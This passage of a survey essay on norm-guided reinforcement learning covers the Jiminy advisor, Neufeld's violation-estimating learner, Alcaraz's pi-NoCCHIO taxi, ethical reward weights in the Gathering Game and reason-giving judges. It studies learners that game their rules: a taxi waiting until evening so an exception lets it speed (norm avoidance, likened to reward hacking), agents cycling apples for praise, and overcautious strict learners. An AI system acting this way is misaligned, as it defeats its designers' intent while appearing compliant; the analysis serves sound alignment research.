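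The ranking therefore determines the outcome, and Liao and colleagues assume that somebody has already supplied it. They suggest that certification authorities might provide the ranking, or the user if the device can't cause serious harm. They also point out that a stakeholder that writes its norms after seeing everyone else's may have an unfair advantage.

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of the advisor that relies less on rankings. It can combine the stakeholders' norms to see whether their joint expertise resolves a dilemma. It decides which stakeholder takes precedence only if this fails, using rules that depend on the context.

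Alcaraz sees several obstacles to attaching Jiminy to a learner. Jiminy recommends actions in advance and doesn't learn from their consequences, so it may approve an action that leads to a situation where every option breaks a norm. It also has to run inside the device, which takes computing power and exposes the stakeholders' norms to anyone who gains access. A manufacturer might not want to reveal how its product works or what it has agreed with other companies.

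### A learner that estimates violations separately

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gave a learner two signals after each action. The first is the reward for its task. The second is a penalty if a theorem prover can derive from the norms and the current situation that the action was forbidden, and zero if it can't. The learner keeps separate Q-values for the two signals, so it can estimate how much reward an action will bring and how many violations will follow.

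Neufeld tested this on a small version of the video game Pac-Man, in which eating a ghost earns 200 points. The norms give Pac-Man a general duty to be benevolent, and two further statements connect this duty to ghosts: eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. Philosophers call these "counts as" statements constitutive norms. They let designers write a general duty once and define separately what falls under it.

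Neufeld also tested a filter that removes forbidden actions before the learner chooses. The table gives the results of 1,000 games after training.

| Learner | Filter | Games won | Average ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Separate estimate of violations | No | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Task reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 0 |
| Separate estimate of violations | Yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

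The filter stopped the ordinary learner from eating ghosts but made it much worse at the game, because the learner had learned a strategy that the filter then blocked. Neufeld compares this to a car that reaches a private road and has to turn back. A learner that has trained with the norms can choose a permitted route from the start. But training with the norms alone reduced violations by only about five-sixths, which suggests keeping a filter if even rare violations are unacceptable.

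Neufeld also proved that the size of the penalty makes no difference to which policies count as ethical. Doubling it doubles the expected penalty of every policy, so the policies with the lowest expected penalty remain the same. (This concerns the separate estimate of violations, not a penalty that designers subtract from the task reward.)

The method doesn't account for whether an agent caused the conflict it faces, a weakness that becomes important with the taxi. Suppose a norm forbids speeding except when driving a dying child to hospital. A driver who uses the exception gets no penalty, which seems right if the emergency was beyond the driver's control. Neufeld notes that a penalty might be appropriate if the agent's own actions had created the conflict.

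### How the judge reaches a verdict

Jiminy evaluates possible actions in advance, whereas the judge in π-NoCCHIO evaluates the situation that results from an action. The avatars also argue about something narrower. They don't recommend what the taxi should do, only whether a particular norm applies. The judge goes through these steps for each norm:

1. It converts the raw data about the situation into facts, such as "in a city" or "on the road".
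2. Each avatar uses its constitutive norms to turn these facts into arguments.
3. The judge combines the avatars' arguments and attacks into one argument graph, which also includes the norm itself as an argument, and computes the grounded extension.
4. If the norm is in the grounded extension and the learner hasn't complied with it, the judge returns −1. Otherwise it returns 0.

The judge then adds up the results, and the learner receives the total as its violation signal.

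In Alcaraz's example, the taxi is stopped on a city road at 16:23, during its working hours. A car park within 40 metres has at least ten free spaces. One avatar represents the taxi company and the other law enforcement.

| Norm | Company's argument for an exception | Law's argument against the exception | What the taxi is doing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stopping on the road | The vehicle is a taxi | There is parking nearby | Standing still | −1 |
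| No speeding | There is no traffic | Cities allow no exceptions | Standing still | 0 |

The company argues that taxis need to stop to let customers in and out, and this argument attacks the norm against stopping. The law's argument about parking attacks the company's argument, and nothing attacks the law's. The judge therefore accepts the parking argument, rejects the company's argument and accepts the norm. The taxi has stopped, so it has violated that norm. The norm against speeding also applies, but the taxi is complying with it. The total is −1.

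If there were no car park, the exception would hold and the taxi could stop. An avatar can also limit its own stakeholder's exceptions. For example, the company's avatar has an argument that the taxi is out of service, which would defeat the company's exception outside working hours.

This design improves on AJAR's separate graphs by putting the company's and the law's arguments over the same norm in one graph, where arguments from either side can counter those from the other.

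But the process favours whoever proposes an exception. An exception succeeds unless another stakeholder has foreseen it and written a reply. If two arguments attack each other and the norm's status depends on them, the judge consults a ranking of the stakeholders. If the ranking doesn't settle it, the judge treats the norm as not applying, and the learner can ignore it without penalty.

It therefore matters which stakeholders have an avatar. Alcaraz mentions that designers could add one for customers or the city administration, but the example includes neither, and pedestrians and other drivers have none of their own. No real taxi company or police force wrote the two avatars in the example. The meaning of "nearby" also depends on the designer's choice of 40 metres and ten free spaces.

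### Violations first, reward second

The taxi now has to pick up a customer who is standing nearby, with a speed limit of 50 kph and the car park still close. Alcaraz gives invented Q-values for four actions:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations (as a negative number) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | +100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 kph | +40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 kph | +60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 kph | +80 | −1 |

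Stopping brings the highest reward because the customer can get in at once, but it breaks the norm against stopping on the road. Driving at 70 kph breaks the speed limit. The learner first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, which leaves 30 and 50 kph. It then picks the one with the higher reward, so it drives to the car park at 50 kph. This is called a lexicographic choice because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

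Alcaraz preferred this method to subtracting a penalty from the reward because the choice would stay the same even if the reward for stopping rose to a million.

If every action leads to a violation, the learner takes one that leads to the fewest. The basic version weights all violations equally, so breaking two minor norms counts as worse than breaking one serious norm. Designers can change this by giving norms different weights, or by sending the learner a separate signal for each norm and ranking the norms.

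Strict priority can also make a learner excessively cautious. In another of Alcaraz's examples, three actions have these Q-values:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations (as a negative number) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 |
| b | 20 | −1 |
| c | 15 | −0.2 |

The strict learner picks a. It would pick a even if c's expected violations were only −0.001, a difference that could come from an inaccurate estimate. Alcaraz therefore proposes a variant with a tolerance margin, δ. This learner keeps every action whose expected violations are within δ of the best, then picks the one with the highest reward. With δ = 0.3, it keeps a and c, and picks c.

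Designers have to choose δ, a margin that applies separately at each step. A learner with δ = 1 can accept one extra violation now and another at the next opportunity, so δ doesn't limit the total number of violations on a trip.

A similar problem arises when norms have different priorities. Neufeld (2026) points out that some environments carry an unavoidable risk of breaking a high-priority norm. A learner that ranks norms strictly may then ignore its task and every lower-priority norm to avoid even a slight increase in that risk. Neufeld also weakens the strict ranking and reports better overall performance.

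### Four versions of a small city

Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO on a 10 × 10 grid of road, pavement and wall tiles. The taxi has to collect a passenger and deliver them to a building, for which it gets 100 points. At each step it chooses a direction and a speed, and it loses 1 point for a slow move or 0.5 for a fast one. It can collect the passenger on the road or at a parking spot, but it loses 5 points if it uses the parking spot because the passenger takes extra time to get there.

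Three norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding (any fast move) and stopping on the road. The taxi can still speed if it is carrying a passenger in the evening, since the passenger may be late. It can also stop on the road because it is a taxi, unless it is out of service or there is parking nearby.

Alcaraz trained a strict learner and a tolerant one. In the first two versions of the environment, training took 2,000,000 steps, or about ten minutes on an ordinary laptop processor. He then watched each learner follow its best policy.

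In the basic version, Taxi-A, the learner committed no violations and earned 77 of the 79 points possible without them. It missed the other 2 because its observations didn't show exactly when morning was about to end, so it took a step back instead of collecting its passenger.

Taxi-B has no time penalty while the taxi is empty, and gives 50 points for collecting a passenger (45 at the parking spot). The learner again ended up with no violations and the best possible score of 140.5. Early in training, its average reward fell along with its violations, because it first discovered the bonus for collecting the passenger on the road, then learned that this broke a norm, and took some time to find the parking spot.

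In Taxi-C, a simulated human cancelled the exception to the speed limit at random, with a probability of 10%. Alcaraz concluded from traces of the learner's behaviour that the learner obeyed the limit when the human enforced it and otherwise continued to use the exception.

In Taxi-D, a shortcut crosses one pavement tile. The strict learner didn't take it, but the tolerant learner, with a margin of 1, did and earned a higher reward while committing one violation.

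These results show that the parts of the system work together. The learner received only a reward and a count of violations, yet it learned to respect norms whose exceptions depended on the time of day, its passenger and nearby parking. But the test was easy in some respects, with only three norms (one of them without exceptions), two stakeholders and a tiny city. Alcaraz compared the two variants only with each other, so the experiments don't show whether π-NoCCHIO does better than Neufeld's learner or a simple penalty. Computing the grounded extension should scale to larger sets of arguments, since it took about 6 milliseconds for a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks.

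### Human overrides

The override in Taxi-C works because the learner's observations can include a label for each norm. A human operator can set the label to "on", which enforces the norm at the next step regardless of exceptions, or "off", which suspends it. The label "none" leaves the decision to the avatars. During training, the system sets these labels at random and computes violations accordingly, which trains the learner to respond to each label.

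An operator can therefore change the taxi's behaviour immediately, without retraining it, but only by switching existing norms on and off. The learner wouldn't be able to follow a new norm, because it hasn't trained with it.

The labels also create a security risk, since an attacker who changed them could switch off the speed limit. Alcaraz suggests leaving the most sensitive norms unlabeled so that nobody can override those norms. Designers would then have to predict which norms people will never have a good reason to suspend.

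### Removing the avatars and reconnecting them

After training, the learner chooses actions from its Q-values without the judge. The company that deploys the taxi can then remove the avatars, so the vehicle doesn't contain the stakeholders' norms and arguments. This addresses Alcaraz's concern about privacy in Jiminy. The overrides still work because the learner has learned what the labels mean.

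If the taxi causes an accident, investigators can reconnect the avatars and give them the data from that moment. The avatars then work out which norms applied and which exceptions succeeded. Alcaraz thinks investigators should need something like a search warrant to do this.

This would help establish whether the taxi broke a norm, but not necessarily why. If the avatars show that stopping was forbidden and the taxi stopped anyway, it might have had no better option, or its estimates might have been wrong. Investigators would also need the taxi's Q-values to tell which. They would need the original version of the avatars too, because a stakeholder could change its rules after the accident.

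Removing the avatars also cuts off the judge's violation signal. If the law changes or the company revises its exceptions, the taxi can't adapt until designers reconnect the avatars and retrain it. Removal protects the stakeholders only from people with access to the deployed taxi, because whoever runs the training can still read every avatar.

### Waiting for an exception to apply

The taxi got a perfect score in Taxi-B despite a problem with its behavior. It could have collected its passenger earlier, but it waited until evening, when the exception for late passengers allowed it to speed. In this version, an empty taxi lost no points for time, and a taxi with a passenger lost half a point less for each fast move than for each slow one. The score of 140.5 also suggests speeding, since only fast moves deducted half points.

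The judge found no violations because the taxi broke none of the judge's rules. But the exception was presumably meant for taxis that are running late, not for taxis that wait until it allows them to speed. In *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) call it norm avoidance when a learner follows the formal rules of a norm but gets around its purpose.

People do this too. Alcaraz gives the example of people who adopted dogs during COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners were allowed to go outside. Someone who already had a dog, or wanted one anyway, did nothing wrong by walking it.

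Alcaraz distinguishes norm avoidance from reward hacking, because a learner that avoids a norm may still complete its task. The causes are similar, though, since in both cases the designers described what they wanted imperfectly and the learner found a gap that let it earn more reward.

Designers could try to write better exceptions, such as one that depends on the passenger's deadline instead of the time of day. Alcaraz doubts that care alone will solve the problem, because serious flaws have often gone unnoticed in software. The arguments that make π-NoCCHIO flexible also add to the risk, since every exception is a potential loophole.

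### Defining norm avoidance

Alcaraz's definition separates complying with a norm from not violating it. A taxi that speeds under a valid exception isn't complying with the speed limit, but it isn't violating it either. Norm avoidance can occur only in this situation, where an exception has defeated the norm and the learner doesn't comply. The definition then sets out two conditions:

1. Something outside the learner's control caused the exception to apply, and the learner has no other way to reach one of its goals that complies with the norm.
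2. The exception came to apply while the learner was pursuing one of its goals by fully compliant means, and there was no compliant way to reach that goal without triggering the exception.

Under Alcaraz's wording, the behaviour counts as norm avoidance if at least one of these conditions fails. But his explanation and test cases make sense only if meeting either condition is enough to excuse the learner. For instance, he accepts driving on the pavement if an obstacle blocks the only road, although the second condition doesn't fit that case.

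To apply the definition, the learner must determine whether it was responsible for the exception. Alcaraz has it learn another set of Q-values, which estimate whether each norm will be defeated. The learner is responsible if it chose an action when another available action would have made the defeat less likely. It stores this result for later steps.

He proposes three remedies. Each extends the lexicographic choice by adding criteria between violations and reward:

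- Lex minimises violations, then non-compliance with norms whose defeat the learner was responsible for, and then maximises reward.
- Lex-C adds two criteria before reward. The learner tries to reach as many of its goals as possible, and then to comply with as many norms as possible, including those that an outside cause has defeated.
- Lex-O uses the same order as Lex-C but excuses the learner if it triggered the exception while properly pursuing a goal.

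Alcaraz tested the remedies on six small decision problems and compared them with a policy that only maximises reward.

| Situation | Behaviour Alcaraz considers correct | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the only road | Drive on the pavement | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| An obstacle blocks the road, but there is a longer route | Take the longer route | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
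| A household can buy from the national grid only if it has consumed less than it needs | Consume the normal amount and don't buy | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| The same household could also share energy with its neighbours | Share energy, then buy | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| A tram can speed only if it is late, and gains by waiting for more passengers | Leave on time | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
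| A tram is at a busy stop, where serving more passengers is one of its goals | Wait, then shorten the next stop instead of speeding | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Lex drives on the pavement even when there is another route. The learner didn't cause the obstacle, so Lex ignores its non-compliance and chooses the option with the higher reward. Lex-C corrects this by ranking compliance above reward.

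Lex-C and Lex-O differ only over the household that shares energy. By sharing, the household consumes less than it needs, which triggers the exception that allows it to buy more. Under Lex-C, the household is responsible for triggering the exception and so can't buy, while Lex-O allows the purchase because sharing was a goal in itself. Alcaraz prefers Lex-O's result but says that anyone who disagrees can use Lex-C, which would be right by their standard in all six cases.

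The results are encouraging, but Alcaraz designed the six problems around the same distinctions as the definition, and every action in them has a certain outcome. The comparison also leaves out the rule that π-NoCCHIO uses, which minimises violations and then maximises reward. The table therefore doesn't show how much the remedies would improve π-NoCCHIO, and Alcaraz doesn't report testing them on the taxi that waited until evening.

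Lex-C and Lex-O also require designers to list the learner's goals, and what counts as avoidance can depend on that list. A tram that waits for more passengers is wrong in one case and right in the other, mainly because the designers made serving the busy stop a goal. A company could excuse a lot of convenient behaviour by adding goals to the list. The remedies also don't cover learners that help each other, such as two taxis that each create the conditions for the other's exception.

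### Extracting arguments from data

Somebody has to write the avatars' arguments and attacks. A manufacturer may be able to pay for this, but ordinary users are unlikely to have the time or expertise. Alcaraz therefore developed ARIA, an algorithm that builds an argument graph from records of decisions. Each record describes a situation and whether somebody took a particular action in it.

ARIA begins with a single argument that represents the action. It searches for a better graph by changing one attack at a time, and prefers graphs that make fewer wrong predictions about the records. If two graphs tie, it prefers the one with fewer attacks, which should be easier to read.

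Alcaraz compared ARIA with a support vector machine, a standard classification method that doesn't produce readable rules. ARIA correctly predicted an average of 91.5% of the test cases across six public datasets, and the support vector machine about 89.5%. This advantage comes entirely from a heart disease dataset, where ARIA scored 79.3% and the support vector machine 57.8%. On the other five, ARIA averaged about 94% and the support vector machine about 96%, which is a small loss of accuracy in exchange for a readable graph.

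These datasets cover subjects such as wine, flowers and congressional votes, so they are a poor test of how well ARIA can recover exceptions to norms. A more relevant test used 200 records from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom an autonomous car should spare in an accident. ARIA's graph predicted 98.4% of the test cases correctly. In one scenario, the car could save two people who were crossing legally or five who were crossing illegally. The graph favoured saving the two, and Alcaraz used it to derive the explanation that they were crossing legally and that the same number of children were at risk either way.

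ARIA must be given the norm in advance and finds only the conditions under which people follow it. To identify the norms, designers would have to use one of the existing methods that Alcaraz reviews. Records of behaviour may also mislead. If many drivers speed when there is no traffic, ARIA could turn this habit into an exception, even if the same drivers would want an autonomous taxi to obey the limit. Alcaraz cites research showing that people don't expect humans and machines to meet the same moral standards. He also warns that a dataset may mix groups with different views of a norm, and ARIA doesn't separate these groups.

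Alcaraz evaluated ARIA and the taxi separately, so no learner has yet trained with avatars that ARIA produced. Before anyone uses such an avatar, the people it represents should check its graph. They might find it easier to spot a bad exception than to write a good one, but that would also need testing.

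## How much weight the moral reward needs: the ethical Gathering Game

Alcaraz kept the taxi's violations separate from its task reward so that no reward could be large enough to outweigh them. The alternative is to add a moral score to the task reward and calculate how much weight it needs. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for calculating this weight and proves that, under certain conditions, the best policy with that weight is ethical.

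In this method, designers build the moral evaluation into the environment, which returns a single number to the learner, so there is no separate judging agent. Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, takes the idea from mechanism design, which studies how to set rules so that participants who pursue their own interests still produce a good result. Designers often can't choose who builds the learners or which algorithms the learners use. But if ethical behaviour earns the most reward, any learner that is good enough at maximising reward should end up behaving ethically.

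### Penalties for violations and rewards for good deeds

The learner has an individual objective, which is its ordinary task, and an ethical objective. Under the ethical objective, it loses 1 point for each norm it violates and gains up to 1 point for a praiseworthy action.

The second part is there because some actions, such as giving to charity, are good without being obligatory, which philosophers call supererogatory. A learner that received only penalties would have no reason to do them. Actions that are blameworthy but still permitted score 0, because the researchers didn't want to restrict the learner further.

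The combined reward is:

R = R_individual + w × R_ethical

Here R_ethical is the sum of the penalties and the praise, and w is the ethical weight. A policy counts as ethical if it never violates a norm and earns as much praise as any policy could. The designers want a w for which every optimal policy is ethical and, among the ethical policies, does best at the task. They look for the smallest such w, since a very large one could outweigh the task reward so heavily that the task becomes hard to learn.

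This definition removes much of the difference between duties and good deeds. A learner that misses a chance to be charitable fails the test, just like one that breaks a norm. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues accept that the definition may seem too restrictive, but they need it for the proof.

### Calculating the weight

Suppose a learner has only two policies. The first has an individual return of 10 and an ethical return of −2, where a return is the total reward over time. The second has an individual return of 6 and an ethical return of 0. If the ethical return has weight w, the combined returns are 10 − 2w and 6, so the second policy is better when w is above 2. At exactly 2 they tie, and the learner might choose either.

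In general, the threshold is the individual return the learner gives up by being ethical, divided by the ethical return it gains. Here that is (10 − 6) ÷ (0 − (−2)) = 2. Each unethical policy has its own threshold, and the weight has to exceed all of them.

Checking every policy would take too long, so the algorithm first finds the "convex hull", which is the set of policies that are optimal for at least one weight. It then compares the ethical policy only with the policy on the hull that has the next-highest ethical return.

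The researchers illustrate this with a game about civility. An agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit another agent, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. A norm prohibits hitting the other agent, and using the bin earns praise. The convex hull contains three policies:

| Policy | Individual return | Ethical return | Weights for which it is optimal |
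|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | 0 to 5.2 |
| Avoid hitting anyone, but don't always use the bin | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Always use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | Above 7 |

The last threshold is (1.43 − 0.59) ÷ (0.24 − 0.12) = 7. With a weight of 7.1, a Q-learning agent learned to use the bin. A designer who only wanted to enforce the norm could set the weight to 6.

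The proof requires that at least one ethical policy exists and that the numbers of states and actions are finite. There are then finitely many policies that always choose the same action in the same state, so one of the thresholds is the highest and any weight above it works. To calculate the weight, the designers need a model of the environment, including how likely each action is to lead to each state. The guarantee covers only optimal policies, so a learner that ends up with a worse one may still behave unethically.

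### Several learners

When several agents learn at once, the best policy for one can depend on what the others do. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, proved that a sufficient weight still exists if each learner has an ethical policy that is best whatever the others do. That condition would fail for a rule such as driving on the same side of the road as everyone else, because the right choice depends on the other drivers.

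Their procedure for finding the weight also requires that any weight large enough to keep a learner ethical when the others behave ethically still be large enough when they don't. The researchers have in mind problems where a few agents can do all that morality requires, such as saving a child from drowning in a pond.

The procedure first finds each learner's best ethical policy by giving ethical rewards strict priority over individual ones. Then, for each learner, it holds the others' ethical policies fixed and calculates the weight that learner needs. All learners get the largest of these weights, because the researchers consider it unfair to reward some agents more than others for the same good deed.

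### Apples and a donation box

The researchers tested the method on a version of the Gathering Game in which two agents collect apples on a small grid. Each agent needs ten apples to survive. Apples grow in three cells, and each of these cells, when empty, has a 5% chance of producing a new apple at each step. Agent 2 is more efficient, so it always gets the apple when both agents step onto the same one.

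The researchers added a donation box, which either agent can put apples into or take them from. The value they wanted the agents to learn was beneficence, or doing good to others. They encoded it as follows:

| Objective | Event | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Having fewer than ten apples, at each step | −1 |
| Individual | Picking up an apple | +1 |
| Individual | Donating an apple | −1 |
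| Ethical: norm | Trying to take from the box with ten or more apples | −1 |
| Ethical: praise | Donating with more than ten apples, if the box isn't full | +0.7 |

A donation therefore brings an immediate reward of 0.7w − 1, which is positive only if w is above about 1.43. The researchers calculated higher weights, probably because donating also takes up a step that the agent could use to collect apples. When the box could hold five apples, Agent 1 needed a weight of 2.6 and Agent 2 needed 1.6, so both got 2.6.

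The agents trained separately with Q-learning for 60,000 episodes. The researchers then ran 50 simulations of 400 steps for each box size and for a version without ethical rewards. The Gini ratio in the table measures inequality between the two agents, from 0 (equal numbers of apples) to 1 (one agent has them all).

| Version | Weight | Agent 1's apples | Agent 2's apples | Apples left in box | Both survived | Gini ratio |
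|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical rewards | – | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Box for 1 apple | 2.2 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box for 5 apples | 2.6 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box for 15 apples | 1.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

Without ethical rewards, no agent used the box and Agent 1 usually died. With them, Agent 2 collected ten apples for itself and then began to donate. Agent 1 took apples from the box until it had enough, and later donated some too.

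Both agents' survival is better evidence than the scores in the smart-grid experiments, because survival is not part of the moral score. The agents' behaviour kept them alive as well as earning ethical points. The falling Gini ratio is weaker evidence. With the largest box, about 15 apples ended up in storage, more than either agent held on average. Agent 1 had fewer apples than with the smallest box, and the gap between the agents narrowed because Agent 2 lost even more.

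The researchers stress that their contribution is mainly theoretical and that they took the ethical rewards as given. They recommend that an ethics expert oversee any real use, since the method would enforce bad moral rewards as effectively as good ones. Designers who revise the rewards also have to check that the weight is still high enough.

### Taking apples in order to donate them

An agent with ten apples can't exploit the rules by taking another from the box and donating it at the next step. It loses 1 ethical point for taking the apple and gains 0.7 for donating it. With a discount factor of 0.8, the total is −1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.44.

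The size of the reward for donating seems to matter under the printed rules, although Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write that their method would encourage the same behaviour with any positive number, such as 2.34. With 2.34, moving the same apple in and out of the box would earn −1 + 0.8 × 2.34 = 0.87 ethical points, so an agent could gain by repeating this indefinitely. A higher weight wouldn't help, because it multiplies the praise as well as the penalty.

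The proof doesn't rule this out because it assumes that some policy has both no violations and the most praise. In this game, an agent can always get more praise by taking apples it doesn't need and donating them. Strictly speaking, the game doesn't meet this assumption even with a reward of 0.7. That reward still works because the penalty is larger than the praise. Chaput's example of an agent that steals an object and gives it away as a present shows the same weakness. Designers could prevent this by ranking norms above praise, or by praising only donations of apples that the agent picked up itself.

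### Weighted sums or strict priority

Alcaraz objects to penalties because the task reward may have no upper limit, and compares this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite prize outweighs any finite loss. He also rejects multiplying the reward by zero after a violation, because that would benefit an agent whose reward was negative, and a second violation would not reduce the reward further.

The guarantee answers this objection if the problem is finite, its rewards have known limits and the designers have an accurate model. In the Gathering Game, an agent earns at most 1 point of individual reward per step, so with a discount factor of 0.8 its individual return is at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5. This limits how much an agent can gain by acting immorally, so a finite weight on the moral reward can outweigh that gain.

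It doesn't answer the objection if the task reward can grow after the designers have set the weight. In the two-policy example, a weight of 3 gives the unethical policy a combined return of 10 − 6 = 4, against 6 for the ethical one. If the unethical policy's individual return rises to 13, its combined return becomes 7 and the learner switches to it. An individual return of a million would require a weight of almost 500,000. Designers could set that weight if they knew the return in advance, but no weight is enough if the reward has no limit.

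Rare violations cause a similar problem. If the unethical policy's ethical return were −0.002 instead of −2, the weight would have to exceed 4 ÷ 0.002 = 2,000. A learner that strictly prioritizes the moral reward would need no such adjustment, but it would be overly cautious in the way that Alcaraz's tolerance margin is meant to reduce.

The weight also depends on which situations the guarantee has to cover. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applies the method to a simulated rescue at a bridge. A weight of 0.53 was enough when the agent always started in the same state, but a weight of 3.56 was needed to make its behaviour ethical from every state. Designers who overlook states the agent can reach may therefore set the weight far too low.

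There is also a theoretical result that seems to contradict the guarantee. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) contains a proof that, except in trivial cases, no single reward function is equivalent to a strict ordering of objectives. The two results are compatible because the weight only has to put the right policy first, not rank all the others correctly. Suppose a third policy has returns of 0 and −1:

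| Policy | Individual return | Ethical return | Combined return with w = 3 | Rank by combined return | Rank by strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | −1 | −3 | 3 | 2 |

Both methods choose B. If the learner never discovers B, the weighted sum favours A, while strict priority favours C, which has a better ethical return than A. This difference could matter in large problems, where learners often miss the best policy.

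Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues defend the weighted sum because it works with ordinary learning algorithms and because designers can't force other people's agents to put ethics first. In the game with room for five apples, they tried learners that received the individual and ethical rewards separately and ranked them. When ethics came first, both agents survived, but Agent 2 ended up with about five fewer apples than under the weighted sum. When the individual objective came first, only Agent 2 survived.

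This is a reasonable argument for combining the rewards when outsiders supply the learners, but it depends on the designers knowing those learners' task rewards. If an outsider's agent gets twice as much reward per apple as the designers assumed, it might take a higher weight to make the agent donate. If the designers control the learner, strict priority seems safer wherever the task reward is uncertain. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) also weakens the case against strict priority by showing that, under certain assumptions, strictly ordered objectives keep some useful properties of ordinary rewards, such as the existence of a fixed policy that is optimal from every starting state.

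### Larger problems and several values

The original method becomes impractical in large environments. Even for two agents, the researchers had to simplify the Gathering Game from more than 5 million states to 18,432. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) replaces the exact calculation with a search and tests it on a five-agent version of the game with more than 10⁶⁴ states.

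They first trained agents that gave ethics strict priority and recorded their ethical return. They then looked for a weight between 0 and 10 that would produce a similar return, starting at 5 and training new agents with each weight they tried. If the new agents' total ethical return was within 4 points of the original agents' return, they tried a lower weight, and otherwise a higher one. They stopped once the range was narrower than 0.2, which took six rounds of training.

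| Efficient agents | Weight found | All five survived, with ethical rewards | All five survived, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.5 | 100% | 10% |
| 4 of 5 | 1.72 | 98% | 66% |

The survival rates come from new agents that trained independently in the finished environments, so they are good evidence that the weights work for this game. Weights of 5 or more lowered individual returns and barely improved ethical ones, which supports looking for a small weight.

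But the larger version has no guarantee. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues assume that a sufficient weight exists, and their test accepts agents that are only approximately ethical. With four efficient agents, the original ethical return was about 29, so a margin of 4 allows a shortfall of almost 14%, some of which could come from norm violations. The one inefficient agent had an individual return of −18.1, compared with −7.9 among the agents that gave ethics strict priority. It nearly always survived, but it probably went short of apples for longer.

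Each of these experiments deals with only one moral value. In 2022, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggested that the method could be extended to several values by ranking them. In a finite problem, designers could in principle calculate a weight for each value large enough to outweigh everything ranked below it.

Knoks and Slavkovik examine agents with a separate reward function for each value and a fixed ranking of the values. They find such agents easier to describe in moral terms than agents with a single reward, because an action can be good in one respect and bad in another. They argue that success at the task should rank last, so that the agent chooses the most rational of the moral policies. Their main reservation is that a fixed ranking gives each value the same relative importance in every situation, so it cannot allow exceptions such as the hospital in the electricity grid.

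## A judge that returns reasons: the bridge rescue experiments

The judges in the electricity grid return only numbers, which don't show what the learner should have done instead, or why. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes a judge that returns both. If a robot passes a drowning person without helping, the judge returns the correct action, attempting a rescue, and the reason for it, that someone was in the water. The learner stores this correction as a rule and applies it whenever someone is in the water.

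Lisa Dargasz built and tested such a learner in a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. In both works, a robot has to carry a package across a narrow river bridge. People wander around and may fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot collides with someone on the bridge, it may push that person in.

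### Reasons as default rules

A reason, in this approach, is a fact that counts for or against an action. The learner records it as a default rule, which links the fact to an obligation and applies unless a more important rule overrides it. The philosopher John Horty developed the logic behind these rules. The bridge needs two of them:

- Bridge rule: if someone is on the bridge, don't push them off.
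- Rescue rule: if someone is in the water, rescue them.

At each step, the learner receives a list of the morally relevant facts, finds the rules they trigger, and works out which actions would fulfil each resulting obligation. If some action fulfils all the obligations, they all bind the learner. Otherwise, a rule with higher priority defeats one with lower priority. If the learner has no priority between the conflicting rules, it picks between them at random. Finally, the learner removes every action that doesn't fit its obligations and chooses from the rest.

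The judge is a function of the state s, the facts l(s) that hold in it, and the learner's action a:

MoralJudge(s, l(s), a) = (φ, X)

Here φ is the obligation that the learner should have followed, and X is the fact that grounds it. The judge is a partial function, meaning it doesn't return an output for every input. If the action was in line with the learner's obligations, the judge returns nothing and the rules stay the same.

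When the judge is a program, no feedback means that it found no violation, but a human judge could also give no feedback because they weren't watching. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes a later architecture in which a "Moral Advisor" can also report that an action was permissible, which would make approval explicit.

### Two corrections at the bridge

Suppose the learner starts with only the bridge rule. Someone falls into the water while the bridge is empty, and the robot continues its delivery. Later, the robot is at the northern end of the bridge with a person directly in front of it, and someone else is drowning on the far side. The robot can only begin the rescue by moving south, which would push the person in front of it off the bridge.

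| | First correction | Second correction |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Someone is in the water | Someone is in the water; someone is on the bridge |
| Learner's rules | Bridge rule | Both rules, no priority |
| What the learner does | Continues the delivery | Picks the bridge rule at random, rules out moving south, and stays put |
| Judge's feedback | Rescue, because someone is in the water | Rescue, because someone is in the water |
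| Change | Adds the rescue rule | Ranks the rescue rule above the bridge rule |

The feedback is the same both times, but its effect depends on what the learner has already learned. After the second correction, the robot puts the rescue first whenever the two rules conflict. If it had picked the rescue rule at random, the judge would have given no feedback and the learner would still have no priority between the rules.

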